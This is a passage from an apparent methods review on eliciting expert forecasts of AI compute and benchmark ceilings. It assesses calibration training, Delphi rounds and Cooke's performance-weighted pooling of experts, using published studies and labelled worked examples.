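The four-step studies look much better, but they also used different people and questions, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the format. Some of it may come from the lower confidence level. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du, which found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. An organiser could therefore ask for 70% ranges and extrapolate to the 95th percentile, but this has the same drawback as O'Hagan's quartiles.

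On a log scale, a threefold correction would widen a 90% range of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP to about 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP. The factor comes from questions about a university and the IT industry, so applying it mechanically to training runs would be unjustified. But if experts on compute are even half as overconfident as McKenzie's participants, the tail of their forecast is badly wrong.

### Comparisons instead of bounds

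In *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, Welsh and Begg (2018) narrow down a wide range through repeated comparisons instead of asking experts for bounds. They argue that people who work outwards from a best guess tend to stop at the near edge of the values they think possible. Their computer program starts with a range that someone other than the expert has set much too wide. It draws two values from this range at random, and the expert says which is closer to the truth and how confident she is. If she is certain that 40 is closer than 80, for example, her answer rules out values of 60 and above. After many such choices, the program returns the values that her answers haven't ruled out.

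Welsh and Begg compared this method with eight ways of asking for values directly, in four experiments covering perception, general knowledge and forecasting. They report that it greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. Choosing between two values may be easier than coming up with one, and seeing many values stops any single number from becoming an anchor. The results are encouraging, but Welsh and Begg developed the method, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

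The starting range is hard to set for ceilings. Welsh and Begg recommend using the natural limits for percentages, and otherwise a database of past outcomes plus a margin at each end. All past training runs are below the feasible limit, so the top of the range would depend mostly on the margin. If the organiser ends the range at 10³¹ FLOP, an expert who believes the limit is 10³² cannot express that. The organiser would at least have to let the experts reject the starting range before the comparisons begin.

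Which value is "closer" also depends on the scale. An expert who thinks the limit is 10³⁰ FLOP should choose 10³¹ over 10²⁸ on a log scale, because it is one power of ten away rather than two. On a linear scale she should choose 10²⁸, because 10³¹ is about nine times as far away. Unless the instructions specify the scale, two experts with identical beliefs can give opposite answers, and the program will cut away opposite ends of the range.

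### Splitting a quantity into factors

In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong compared people's direct estimates of quantities with estimates they made by splitting a quantity into factors, estimating each factor, and multiplying the results. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made estimates worse otherwise. Compute limits are both extreme and uncertain, which is a good reason to split them.

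But MacGregor and Armstrong's finding is about the accuracy of estimates, and an accurate best guess can still come with too narrow a range. Splitting a quantity into factors doesn't by itself correct that. If the factors are independent and an expert's range for each is a third as wide as it should be on a log scale, the range for their product is also a third as wide as it should be.

The upper end also depends heavily on how the factors are related. Suppose the four factors of training compute, from the number of chips to the length of the run, have standard deviations of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on the log scale. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the product is

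√(0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.47,

which puts its 95th percentile at about 6 times the median. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the standard deviations simply add up to 0.8, and the 95th percentile is about 21 times the median. An analyst who multiplies the four separate 95th percentiles gets the factor of 21 in either case. With independent factors, the chance of exceeding that figure is about 0.25%, well below the 5% she probably has in mind. Experts who have split a quantity therefore still need to say how the pieces move together.

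### What calibration training does

Calibration training usually starts with quiz questions. The trainee answers, states how confident she is, and gets feedback. Outcome feedback is the correct answer. Performance feedback compares her confidence with her record, for example by showing that she was right on only 70% of the questions where she claimed 90% confidence. Many courses also teach base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened. Someone forecasting whether Russia will test a long-range missile by a certain date would first look up how often it has tested them in recent years.

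The best-known test comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the test. The team randomly assigned forecasters to a training group or a control group. Each year the forecasters could choose from 100 to 150 political and economic questions. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging independent evidence, statistical models and common biases. Later versions added lessons on political actors and on unexpected events.

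The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. If the control group scored 0.20, for example, the trained group would score between about 0.178 and 0.188. That is a good result for an hour of training, and it held up across four years of real questions. Chang and colleagues included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the comparison could be slightly biased if the training affected who attempted that many.

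Forecasters can improve their Brier scores without becoming better calibrated if they get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and much of this training was about finding and using evidence. Chang and colleagues say future work should find out which parts of the course helped.

Experiments that isolate feedback have given mixed results. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested a training app on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. They found that under 30 minutes of the harder training modestly reduced overconfidence. They call the study exploratory, and the result comes from comparing matched students,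 which protects less against hidden differences than random assignment does.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and stated their confidence. One group received outcome feedback. Another also received a score after every answer and a summary of its over- or underconfidence after every block of questions. Neither group's calibration improved. Martin and Mandel note that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators, so an automated quiz is unlikely to help a panel much.

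*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people trained with an AI system's predictions. Participants judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then with the predictions of an image classifier that was correct about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without either. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy justified. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, which were often close to 0 or 100%. The third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

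Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average slopes of the fitted calibration curves imply that when people in this group said 95%, they were right about 70% of the time before seeing the AI's predictions and about 83% of the time in the final test. They didn't become better than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart, so they had probably learned mainly to give less extreme probabilities.

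That lesson suits questions where the chances start out even, and participants knew that half of the cells were cancerous. It may not suit rare events. Someone who halves the log-odds of all her forecasts, which undoes extremising with a = 2, turns 95% into 81% but also turns 1% into 9%. If her 1% for a run above some very high threshold was well founded, her forecast is now nine times too large. If it was as overconfident as most people's tail estimates are, the change may be an improvement. She can't learn which is true by training on even-odds questions.

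### How far the results carry over to ceilings

Several of the experiments on ranges used quantities without a known maximum, including those in half of McKenzie and colleagues' questions, the animal populations in Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' third study, and the exchange rates in Önkal's. They show that people are overconfident about open-ended quantities too. But the participants were judging ordinary values of those quantities, and nobody asked the ecologists, for example, how large an invertebrate population could ever get.

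The evidence on training is even weaker. Chang and colleagues taught a 95% interval in one early module but scored forecasters on the probabilities they gave to events. Martin and Mandel used choices between two answers, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used yes-or-no judgements. None of these experiments trained people to set the upper ends of ranges for open-ended quantities and then scored those upper ends. The Good Judgment Project's 6% to 11% improvement is therefore evidence that training would help a panel asked whether a model will pass 90% on a test by December, but it is hardly any evidence that training would improve the panel's 95th percentile for compute in 2030.

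McKenzie and colleagues cite Alpert and Raiffa (1982) among older attempts to improve people's ranges directly, which had only modest success. They also describe a 1982 study by Tomassini and colleagues in which professional auditors gave ranges for account balances. The auditors' 98% ranges contained the true value 93% of the time, far better than usual. The auditors had received detailed training in probability distributions and could revise their answers after consulting the experimenters. The study had no untrained group, so the auditors' experience may explain the result as much as the training does. Auditors can also learn from past accounts, while feedback on AI ceilings is scarce.

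Hit rates have another weakness as evidence about upper tails, because they don't distinguish misses above the range from misses below it. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time looks perfectly calibrated even if all her misses are above the range. In that case, the truth exceeds her 95th percentile 10% of the time instead of 5%. A researcher interested in ceilings would have to count the misses above the range separately.

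Counting only those misses takes even more questions than an ordinary check of calibration. Out of 20 independent quantities, an average of one should exceed a well-calibrated expert's 95th percentile, and the chance that three or more do is about 8%. If an expert's true rate of such misses is 15%, three times what it should be, the chance of three or more is only about 60%, so a test that fails everyone with at least three misses would pass about 40% of these overconfident experts. The test would be even weaker for AI questions, since a single jump in chip supply or model quality could push many of the answers above the experts' ranges at once.

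## Experiments on Delphi rounds and group discussion

Unlike calibration training, which works on experts one at a time, Delphi rounds and group discussion let experts learn from each other. In most experiments, this has made the group's estimate somewhat more accurate. The experts' answers also end up much closer together, which can happen even when nobody has learned anything. This convergence is a serious drawback for questions about ceilings, because the answers furthest from the middle tend to move most.

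### One question over two rounds

Suppose seven experts estimate the largest training run that anyone could complete by the end of 2030. After the first round, the organiser sends everyone the median, the two quartiles, and the reasons given by experts whose answers fell outside the quartiles. The experts then answer again, still anonymously. The table shows invented answers as base-10 logarithms of training FLOP.

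| Expert | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28.0 | 28.6 |
| B | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| C | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| D | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| E | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| F | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| G | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| Median | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Quartiles | 28.5 and 30.0 | 29.0 and 29.8 |

A had written that a single site would have to power the whole run, and G had written that companies would spread it over dozens of sites. B found G's reason convincing and raised her estimate past the median. A, F and G moved towards the middle, and the other three kept their answers. The median estimate doubled from 10^29.2 to 10^29.5 FLOP entirely because B crossed it, since estimates that move towards the median without crossing it don't change it.

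Meanwhile, the gap between the quartiles shrank from a factor of about 32 to about 6. If each expert's answer is the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both rounds, the linear pool's probability that the limit exceeds 10³¹ falls from 12% to 1%, even though the median rose. Quantile averaging gives less than 0.1% in both rounds, because disagreement between experts doesn't widen its distribution.

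Whether the panel should have lowered that chance depends on why G lowered her estimate, which the organiser can't tell from the numbers alone. If another expert told her about a chip shortage she hadn't known about, the lower figure is better. If she lowered it only because six colleagues had given lower numbers, the panel has lost information about the upper tail.

### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

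heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the founding experiment. Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and after further rounds the range was 167 to 360. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, give their aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of the group. They certainly got closer agreement, but nobody could check the answer, so the experiment can't show that the agreement was reliable.

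Later experiments at the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation where the two men worked, used questions with known answers. For *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) asked students for almanac facts, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, and showed them the group's median and quartiles between rounds. Across 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and didn't change on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, though usually only slightly. Groups that answered again without feedback didn't improve, so answering twice doesn't by itself explain the gain.

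Dalkey also compared Delphi with face-to-face meetings. The Delphi median was closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions and the meeting's consensus on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. He cites a stronger result from Campbell, who had groups forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on 2 than groups that could choose how to work. When the Delphi groups then met to agree on answers to a few of the same questions, most of those answers became less accurate.

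*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) tallies the results of studies like these. A one-round average is the simple average of answers from people who never interact, or of a Delphi panel's first answers.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round averages | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary groups | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

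Their abstract gives only one tie between Delphi and ordinary groups, but their text lists two. They also describe a study by Brockhoff in which Delphi did better than ordinary groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts.

The count of 12 studies to 2 is weaker evidence for Delphi than it looks. Only five of the 12 found a statistically significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not or by an amount that could be chance. The last two found an advantage only on some types of question. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would. In Jolson and Rossow's study, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on other questions. This result is worrying for forecasts of AI ceilings,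 because it isn't clear that anyone is an expert in predicting when a benchmark will saturate.

An earlier review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found no clear advantage for Delphi over other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong's 2011 experiment with 227 people, which *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) summarises, compared Delphi with meetings, prediction markets and nominal groups. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the forecast. In a nominal group, people make estimates alone, discuss them, and then finalise them alone. Delphi and nominal groups were more accurate than meetings. Compared with the participants' initial estimates, the average error fell by 3.6 points with Delphi, 3.1 with nominal groups and 3.05 with markets, but the differences between these three were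 also not statistically reliable.

The discussion step of the IDEA protocol resembles that of a nominal group. Hanea and colleagues report that experts in several IDEA studies stayed close to their first estimates and changed them only when they heard good reasons, and that discussion usually improved the group's judgement. In a 2018 test by Hemming and colleagues, six of eight groups were more accurate in the second round than 75% of the individuals. Averaging may account for much of that advantage, because the test compared groups with individuals. Independent tests would be more convincing, since the evidence comes largely from people who developed the protocol.

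*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* explains that discussion sometimes helps by showing people that they have misread the question. This alone could justify discussing ceilings, since experts who have different kinds of limit in mind will probably notice the difference within minutes.

### Who moves, and how far

To find out why the median improved, Dalkey compared the people who kept their first answer to a question with those who changed it. Those who kept theirs had generally been more accurate, so when the others move towards the group's average, the average shifts towards the more accurate answers.

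For example, suppose half of a panel keep their answers, which average 29.8 on the log scale. The other half start with an average of 29.0, and each of them moves halfway to the overall average of 29.4. Their average rises to 29.2, which brings the overall average to 29.5. If the truth is 29.8, the panel's average is now closer to it, although nobody has learned a new fact. The panel's average has moved by only 0.1, but the standard deviation among those who changed their answers has halved.

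This doesn't explain all of the improvement. Dalkey found that among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, so the second round also seemed to draw out some knowledge that the first had missed. He describes a pull towards the median and a pull towards the true answer, of which the first was much stronger.

An expert whose estimate is right but far above everyone else's is therefore under pressure to change it. In Dalkey's experiments, the people who kept their answers tended to be near the median already, where there was little pressure to move. G's estimate of 10^31.5 FLOP put her under the most pressure of anyone on her panel, regardless of what she knew about data centres.

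*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports a 2021 study by Silver and colleagues of 969 discussions by 211 teams, which found that discussion improved accuracy only when the more accurate members were already the more confident ones. In Dalkey's groups, the correlation between accuracy and self-rated confidence or competence varied from 0.07 to 0.65. Experts on AI capability ceilings get so little feedback that their correlation may well be at the low end of that range.

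### False convergence

*Convergence* is the narrowing of the experts' answers over the rounds, and it is false when their errors don't shrink in proportion. *Delphi Critique* argues that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion" instead of real consensus. Dalkey's own data partly support this. In the first round, the average error was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the answers, so wide disagreement was a useful warning of a large error. After feedback, the error was larger relative to the spread, and he concluded that the answers had converged too much.

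A forecaster who treats the final spread as the panel's uncertainty will then be overconfident. If the first-round spread is a correct 90% range, errors follow a bell curve, and feedback halves the range while reducing the typical error by a tenth, the new range will contain the truth only about 64% of the time.

Even the first-round spread may be too narrow. In two experiments, Dalkey asked people for three quartiles instead of a single number and added up the resulting curves. On average, the combined distributions had standard deviations about three times those of the single estimates. An organiser interested in the upper tail should ask each expert for a distribution, because the scatter of their best guesses leaves out most of the uncertainty.

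These experiments give little evidence about how often the experts' ranges contain the true value. Dalkey scored the accuracy of single estimates, as did Graefe and Armstrong, and Rowe and Wright's count also measures the accuracy of the group's answer. A method can do well on all these measures while making the ranges worse.

In a more relevant but unpublished experiment, Lyon, Fidler, Wintle and Burgman asked participants to give ranges for a series of quantities, then judge how likely their own range and someone else's were to contain the truth. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, overconfidence was about 7 percentage points lower when people judged someone else's range, across four replications with 111 people in total. A panel on ceilings could easily adopt this method by asking each expert how likely the true limit is to exceed a colleague's highest value.

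### Feeding back reasons

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early form of Delphi in which only experts whose answers fell outside the quartiles had to defend or reconsider them. This rule brings out the arguments for an unusually high limit, but it also makes holding that view more work than giving it up.

The evidence on whether sharing reasons improves accuracy is mixed. Dalkey compared a group that received summaries of its members' reasons with one that didn't, and found no gain in accuracy. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave forecasters different feedback between rounds: one group received averages, another received reasons without averages, and a third received nothing. Accuracy improved most in the group that received reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth.

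The quality of the reasons may explain the difference. Dalkey's students had only their general knowledge, and he suspected that hard information would have helped more than further opinions. An expert who knows the delivery dates for power transformers can give a panel information it can check.

Rowe and Wright recommend circulating the average together with reasons from every expert, including those near the middle. Best's 1974 study gives some support for adding reasons to averages. But the successful group in Rowe and Wright's own experiment didn't see the averages, so for a question about a ceiling it may be better to circulate the reasons first and hold back the median. Dalkey suggested instead telling each person only her percentile within the group. G would then learn that her estimate was the highest without being given a number to move towards.

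### Stopping without consensus

Defenders of Delphi reply that it doesn't have to aim at consensus. Dalkey notes that the group's answer is a statistical summary, so wide disagreement can remain at the end. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to stop once the answers are stable, even if they are far apart. They think it is a mistake to run more rounds to force agreement between experts who have fundamental reasons to differ.

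Discussion can help a group much more when its members think they are supposed to criticise ideas than when they think they are supposed to agree. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes a 2001 experiment by Postmes and colleagues in which groups had to choose the best candidate for a job. Some groups had first worked on a task that encouraged consensus, and others on one that encouraged criticism. Before the discussion, 11% of members in each kind of group chose the right candidate. Afterwards, 67% did in the critical groups and 22% in the consensus groups. The hiring task had a correct answer that people could find by sharing information, so the benefit may be smaller for forecasts of AI capability ceilings.

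Defenders of Delphi also point out, fairly, that laboratory versions often use students and leave out the exchange of reasons, but many of the results in Delphi's favour come from the same simplified versions. Allowing participants to disagree also doesn't stop a visible median from drawing their estimates toward it.

That pull continues with each extra round. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that the spread usually keeps shrinking from round to round, but accuracy doesn't keep improving. Accuracy peaked at the second round in one of his later experiments, the third in Brockhoff's and the fourth in one by Erffmeyer and colleagues. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, which tested work teams on sales forecasts, the first round of Delphi was among the steps that improved accuracy most.

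Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to be right to change their minds when the group is varied and protects minority opinion. A panel on ceilings can protect minority opinion by keeping every expert's first-round distribution and publishing the pooled upper tail from both rounds. If the chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP falls from 12% to 1% between rounds, the organiser should ask the experts who lowered their estimates what changed their minds. If they can't name a fact or an argument, the first-round tail is safer to use.

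## Panels scored on questions with known answers

If experts still disagree after a discussion, the organiser may want to give more weight to those who judge uncertainty well. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst finds them by testing the whole panel on calibration questions. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports data from 107 such panels. These data are some of the best evidence on how far to trust experts' ranges, although the questions were about ordinary values rather than ceilings.

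### From ten answers to a weight

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the procedure. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every calibration question. These divide the possible values into four bins, to which she has in effect given probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst works out the share s of the true answers that fell into each bin, and calculates

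2M Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k),

where M is the number of questions and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads off a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. High scores are good. Below 0.05, the analyst would normally reject the hypothesis that the expert is statistically accurate.

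The table shows three experts who have each answered ten questions. The counts come from Hanea and Nane, and the information scores are invented.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 58% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 42% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

A's accuracy score is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin. B gave the same estimates as A, except that four of her medians equalled the true answers. The rules count an exact hit as falling below the median, so those four medians reduced her score by more than half. Hanea and Nane use this case to warn against reading much into differences between good scores. The warning doesn't apply to C, whose ranges missed six of the ten answers.

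The information score rewards experts for committing themselves. For each question, the analyst takes the interval that contains everyone's percentiles, plus the overshoot at each end, and works out the fraction r of it that each of the expert's bins covers. The score is

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. The score doesn't simply measure the width of the range, though. An expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, because she has squeezed 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

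An expert's weight is her accuracy score times her information score, divided by the sum of these products for the panel. If her accuracy score is below a cut-off, she gets no weight. C has the most informative ranges in the table, but she would have got only 0.3% of the weight even without a cut-off. This is because accuracy scores often differ by several powers of ten within a panel, while information scores vary much less.

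The analyst can set the cut-off at 0.05, but she normally optimises it by trying each expert's accuracy score and keeping the one whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information on the calibration questions. This can leave a single expert with all the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports results for 33 panels, and the weighted pool had the same scores as the best expert in 12 of them.

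That can greatly change the forecast for an upper tail. Suppose A and B are the two compute experts from the theory section, one with a median of 10²⁸ FLOP and the other with 10³¹. With the weights in the table, the pool's chance of exceeding 10³¹ is 29% if A is the high expert and 21% if B is. If the cut-off excludes B, those chances become 50% and about one in a billion. The analyst's choice between these forecasts would depend on a few medians on unrelated questions.

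### What the accuracy test misses

Ten questions are too few to identify many kinds of bad forecaster. An expert scores 0.55 for calibration if her ranges are so wide that they contain every answer and five answers fall on each side of her medians. This is why experts also receive an information score.

Like a plain hit rate, the test treats misses above and below an expert's range alike. Suppose three of the ten true answers are above an expert's 95th percentile, none is below her 5th, and the other seven split four and three around her medians. A calibrated expert would have three or more answers above her 95th percentile only about once in 87 tests, but this expert's accuracy score is 0.06, so she passes. She would have got the same score if all three misses had been below her range.

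Hanea and Nane show by simulation that the score is also only approximate. With ten questions, the true distribution of the test result is quite far from chi-squared. They recommend at least 15 questions for a workshop of a day or more, up from the eight to ten that Cooke originally advised.

### The results of 49 panels

Cooke's 2022 comparison of pooling rules used 49 studies from a database at Delft University of Technology, all carried out since 2006. The 530 experts in these studies answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. Only 140 of the experts, or 26%, passed the accuracy test at the 5% level.

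The pools did much better, unless the analyst averaged quantiles.

| | Performance weights | Linear pool, equal weights | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels rejected at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Panels rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average accuracy score | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average information score | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Panels in which the rule had the best product | 40 | 5 | 4 |

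Even if all 49 pools were perfectly calibrated, the test would reject two or three by chance, so the linear pool and performance weighting did about as well on this test as perfectly calibrated pools would. Quantile averaging is as informative as performance weighting, but its ranges are often in the wrong place, as one would expect from a rule that ignores how far apart the experts are. These misplaced ranges are the best empirical reason to prefer a linear pool for the upper tail of a ceiling.

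Quantile averaging can fail badly. In a study of oil with six experts and 20 questions, its accuracy score was about two in ten billion, while the linear pool scored 0.88. In another study, on IQ and earnings, quantile averaging scored a respectable 0.45, even though the experts' ranges were about as informative and also failed to overlap. Cooke found no feature of a study that would have reliably warned the analyst beforehand. The scores differed because of where the true answers fell, which nobody knows in advance for a ceiling.

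Performance weighting had the highest product of statistical accuracy and informativeness in 40 of the 49 panels, but the comparison overstates its performance because Cooke scored the weights on the same questions he had used to set them.

### Holding questions back

A fair test would score the weights on new questions, ideally the ones the panel met to answer. Colson and Cooke point out that this is rarely possible, so researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score them on the rest.

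Robert Clemen first raised the problem. When he left out one question at a time, performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that testing a pool by leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If ten tosses give five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. But if an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, so the pool gives that tail only a 32% chance. Each head likewise gets only a 32% chance when it is left out. Over all ten tosses,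 the pool's likelihood is about a hundred times lower than with equal weights.

This example is weaker than it looks because it assumes an exactly even tally. With eight heads and two tails, the same procedure would favour the weighted pool. If the analyst scores independent questions one at a time, leaving one out gives a fair estimate, averaged over every possible tally, of how weights based on nine questions would do on a tenth. The classical model scores a set of answers jointly, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. Colson and Cooke make a stronger argument when they say that removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more, which makes the weights unstable.

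They prefer to set the weights on 80% of the questions, test them on the other 20%, and average over all the ways of making that split. In this test, performance weights had the better product in 26 of 33 studies, about a one-in-a-thousand result by chance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to all 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

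On the held-out questions, performance-weighted pools had an average accuracy score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equally weighted pools. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. However, Colson and Cooke found that the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. For most purposes, the narrower ranges are worth the small loss in accuracy.

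It is riskier for an upper tail. A 20% split holds back two of ten calibration questions, and a calibrated pool would have a true answer above its 95th percentile on only one question in 20, so each test provides almost no evidence about the top bin. For forecasting a ceiling, a more useful measure would be how often the truth exceeded each pool's 95th percentile across all 580 questions.

The weights can be unstable. For a 2018 panel on ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of its 16 questions to set the weights. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one trial, and for seven of the eight, that weight ranged from 0% to 100%. The cross-validation results therefore support the method in general, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, but not any particular set of weights.

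Their best evidence that experts really differ comes from another test. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each "scrambled expert" had a random mixture of colleagues' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times for each panel. If differences in performance were only luck, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages, where luck would produce two or three such panels. (Shuffling spreads the bad answers around, so fewer people keep a good score.)

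So some experts are consistently better than others, at least across similar questions in one sitting. Cooke and colleagues concede that the cross-validation results might not extend to the questions of interest if the differences between experts came from something about the session or the choice of calibration questions.

Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. The data are public, and other researchers have used them, but new panels run by people with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

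### Averages that don't settle

Organisers often ask experts for a single best guess and average the answers, hoping that errors cancel as the panel grows. Cooke tested this in a 2025 paper on 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. The 698 experts made over 10,000 forecasts of 586 quantities. He measured each error as a fraction of the true value, |f − r| / r, where f is the expert's median and r is the true value.

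These errors are very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous values turn up often enough to dominate the average. For example, if one divides 1 by random numbers between 0 and 1, half of the results are below 2, but one in a thousand is above 1,000 and one in a million is above a million. However many numbers one draws, the next huge value can push the average up again. Likewise, the running average of the experts' errors never settled. One group forecast was off by eight orders of magnitude because the true value was tiny, but the average error of the group forecasts kept growing even after Cooke removed all the questions with true values below 0.1.

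Averaging the experts' medians was hardly better than choosing an expert at random, and larger panels tended to have larger average errors. The same could happen with compute forecasts. If nine experts estimate 10²⁹ FLOP and one estimates 10³³, that one estimate raises the plain average a thousandfold, to about 10³².

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts shouldn't combine point forecasts at all. Adding experts or diversifying the panel made the point forecasts worse, but improved the panel's statistical accuracy when experts gave probabilities.

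An earlier panel on food-borne illness shows why pooling distributions works better than averaging medians. Its 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. The median of the linear pool was close to 200, because a few very high guesses raise an average of medians much more than they move the middle of a pooled distribution. Over the 49 studies, the average error was about 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians and 3.8 times for the median of the linear pool. That gap comes mostly from a few very large errors, as the geometric means of the errors, which outliers affect little, were 0.63 and 0.43.

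Cooke's use of percentage error also creates some of the fat tail. If the true limit is 10²⁸ FLOP, a forecast of 10³¹ has an error of 99,900%, while a forecast of 10²⁵, equally far off on a log scale, has an error of 99.9%. Choosing compute experts by percentage error would therefore favour people who guess low, which is the wrong bias for a question about an upper limit. Errors measured on a log scale might well settle as the panel grows. The case for asking experts for distributions doesn't depend on this, but anyone who averages point forecasts of compute should at least average the logarithms.

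Agreement among experts was no guide to quality either. Panels whose experts tended to err on the same side of the truth had lower statistical accuracy, though they also had smaller percentage errors. Cooke also examined whether experts' ranges caught or missed the same answers. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues in this way were the more accurate ones in panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels. Both measures require the true answers, so they differ somewhat from the agreement an organiser sees when estimates converge over Delphi rounds.

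### Calibration questions for AI and chips

Hanea and Nane sort calibration questions by whether they come from the same subject as the question of interest or an adjacent one, and by whether their answers already exist or lie in the future. The best questions are on the same subject and resolve soon after the panel meets. They should also require experts to combine several uncertainties, as the question of interest does, rather than recall a fact.

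When the question of interest has no precedent, organisers have to draw calibration questions from an adjacent subject. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species in which its effects had not been studied, so its calibration questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and another parasite in the same species. AI panels could do something similar, and the questions below are suggestions.

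| Ceiling | Calibration question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ceiling of a benchmark | What share of the answers in a similar benchmark will an audit now under way find to be wrong? | Auditors may disagree about what counts as wrong |
| Feasible limit on compute | How many AI chips will a named manufacturer ship next quarter? | Tests knowledge of normal output |
| Feasible limit on compute | What is the most power that any single data centre will draw by the end of the year? | A record can be far below the limit |
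| Feasible limit on compute | How many aircraft did a named country build in its peak year of wartime production? | A different industry |

The audit question asks for nearly the same judgement as the real one, so performance weights would be reasonable there.

The chip question is much weaker evidence. An expert can do well on it by following the manufacturer's own forecasts, which don't estimate how much the industry could make if someone paid for everything it could produce. The wartime question is about the wrong industry, but its answer is closer to a feasible limit because the country was trying to produce as much as it could. Using both kinds of question would be better than using either alone, but it would still give only indirect evidence of skill at judging a maximum that nobody has tried to reach.

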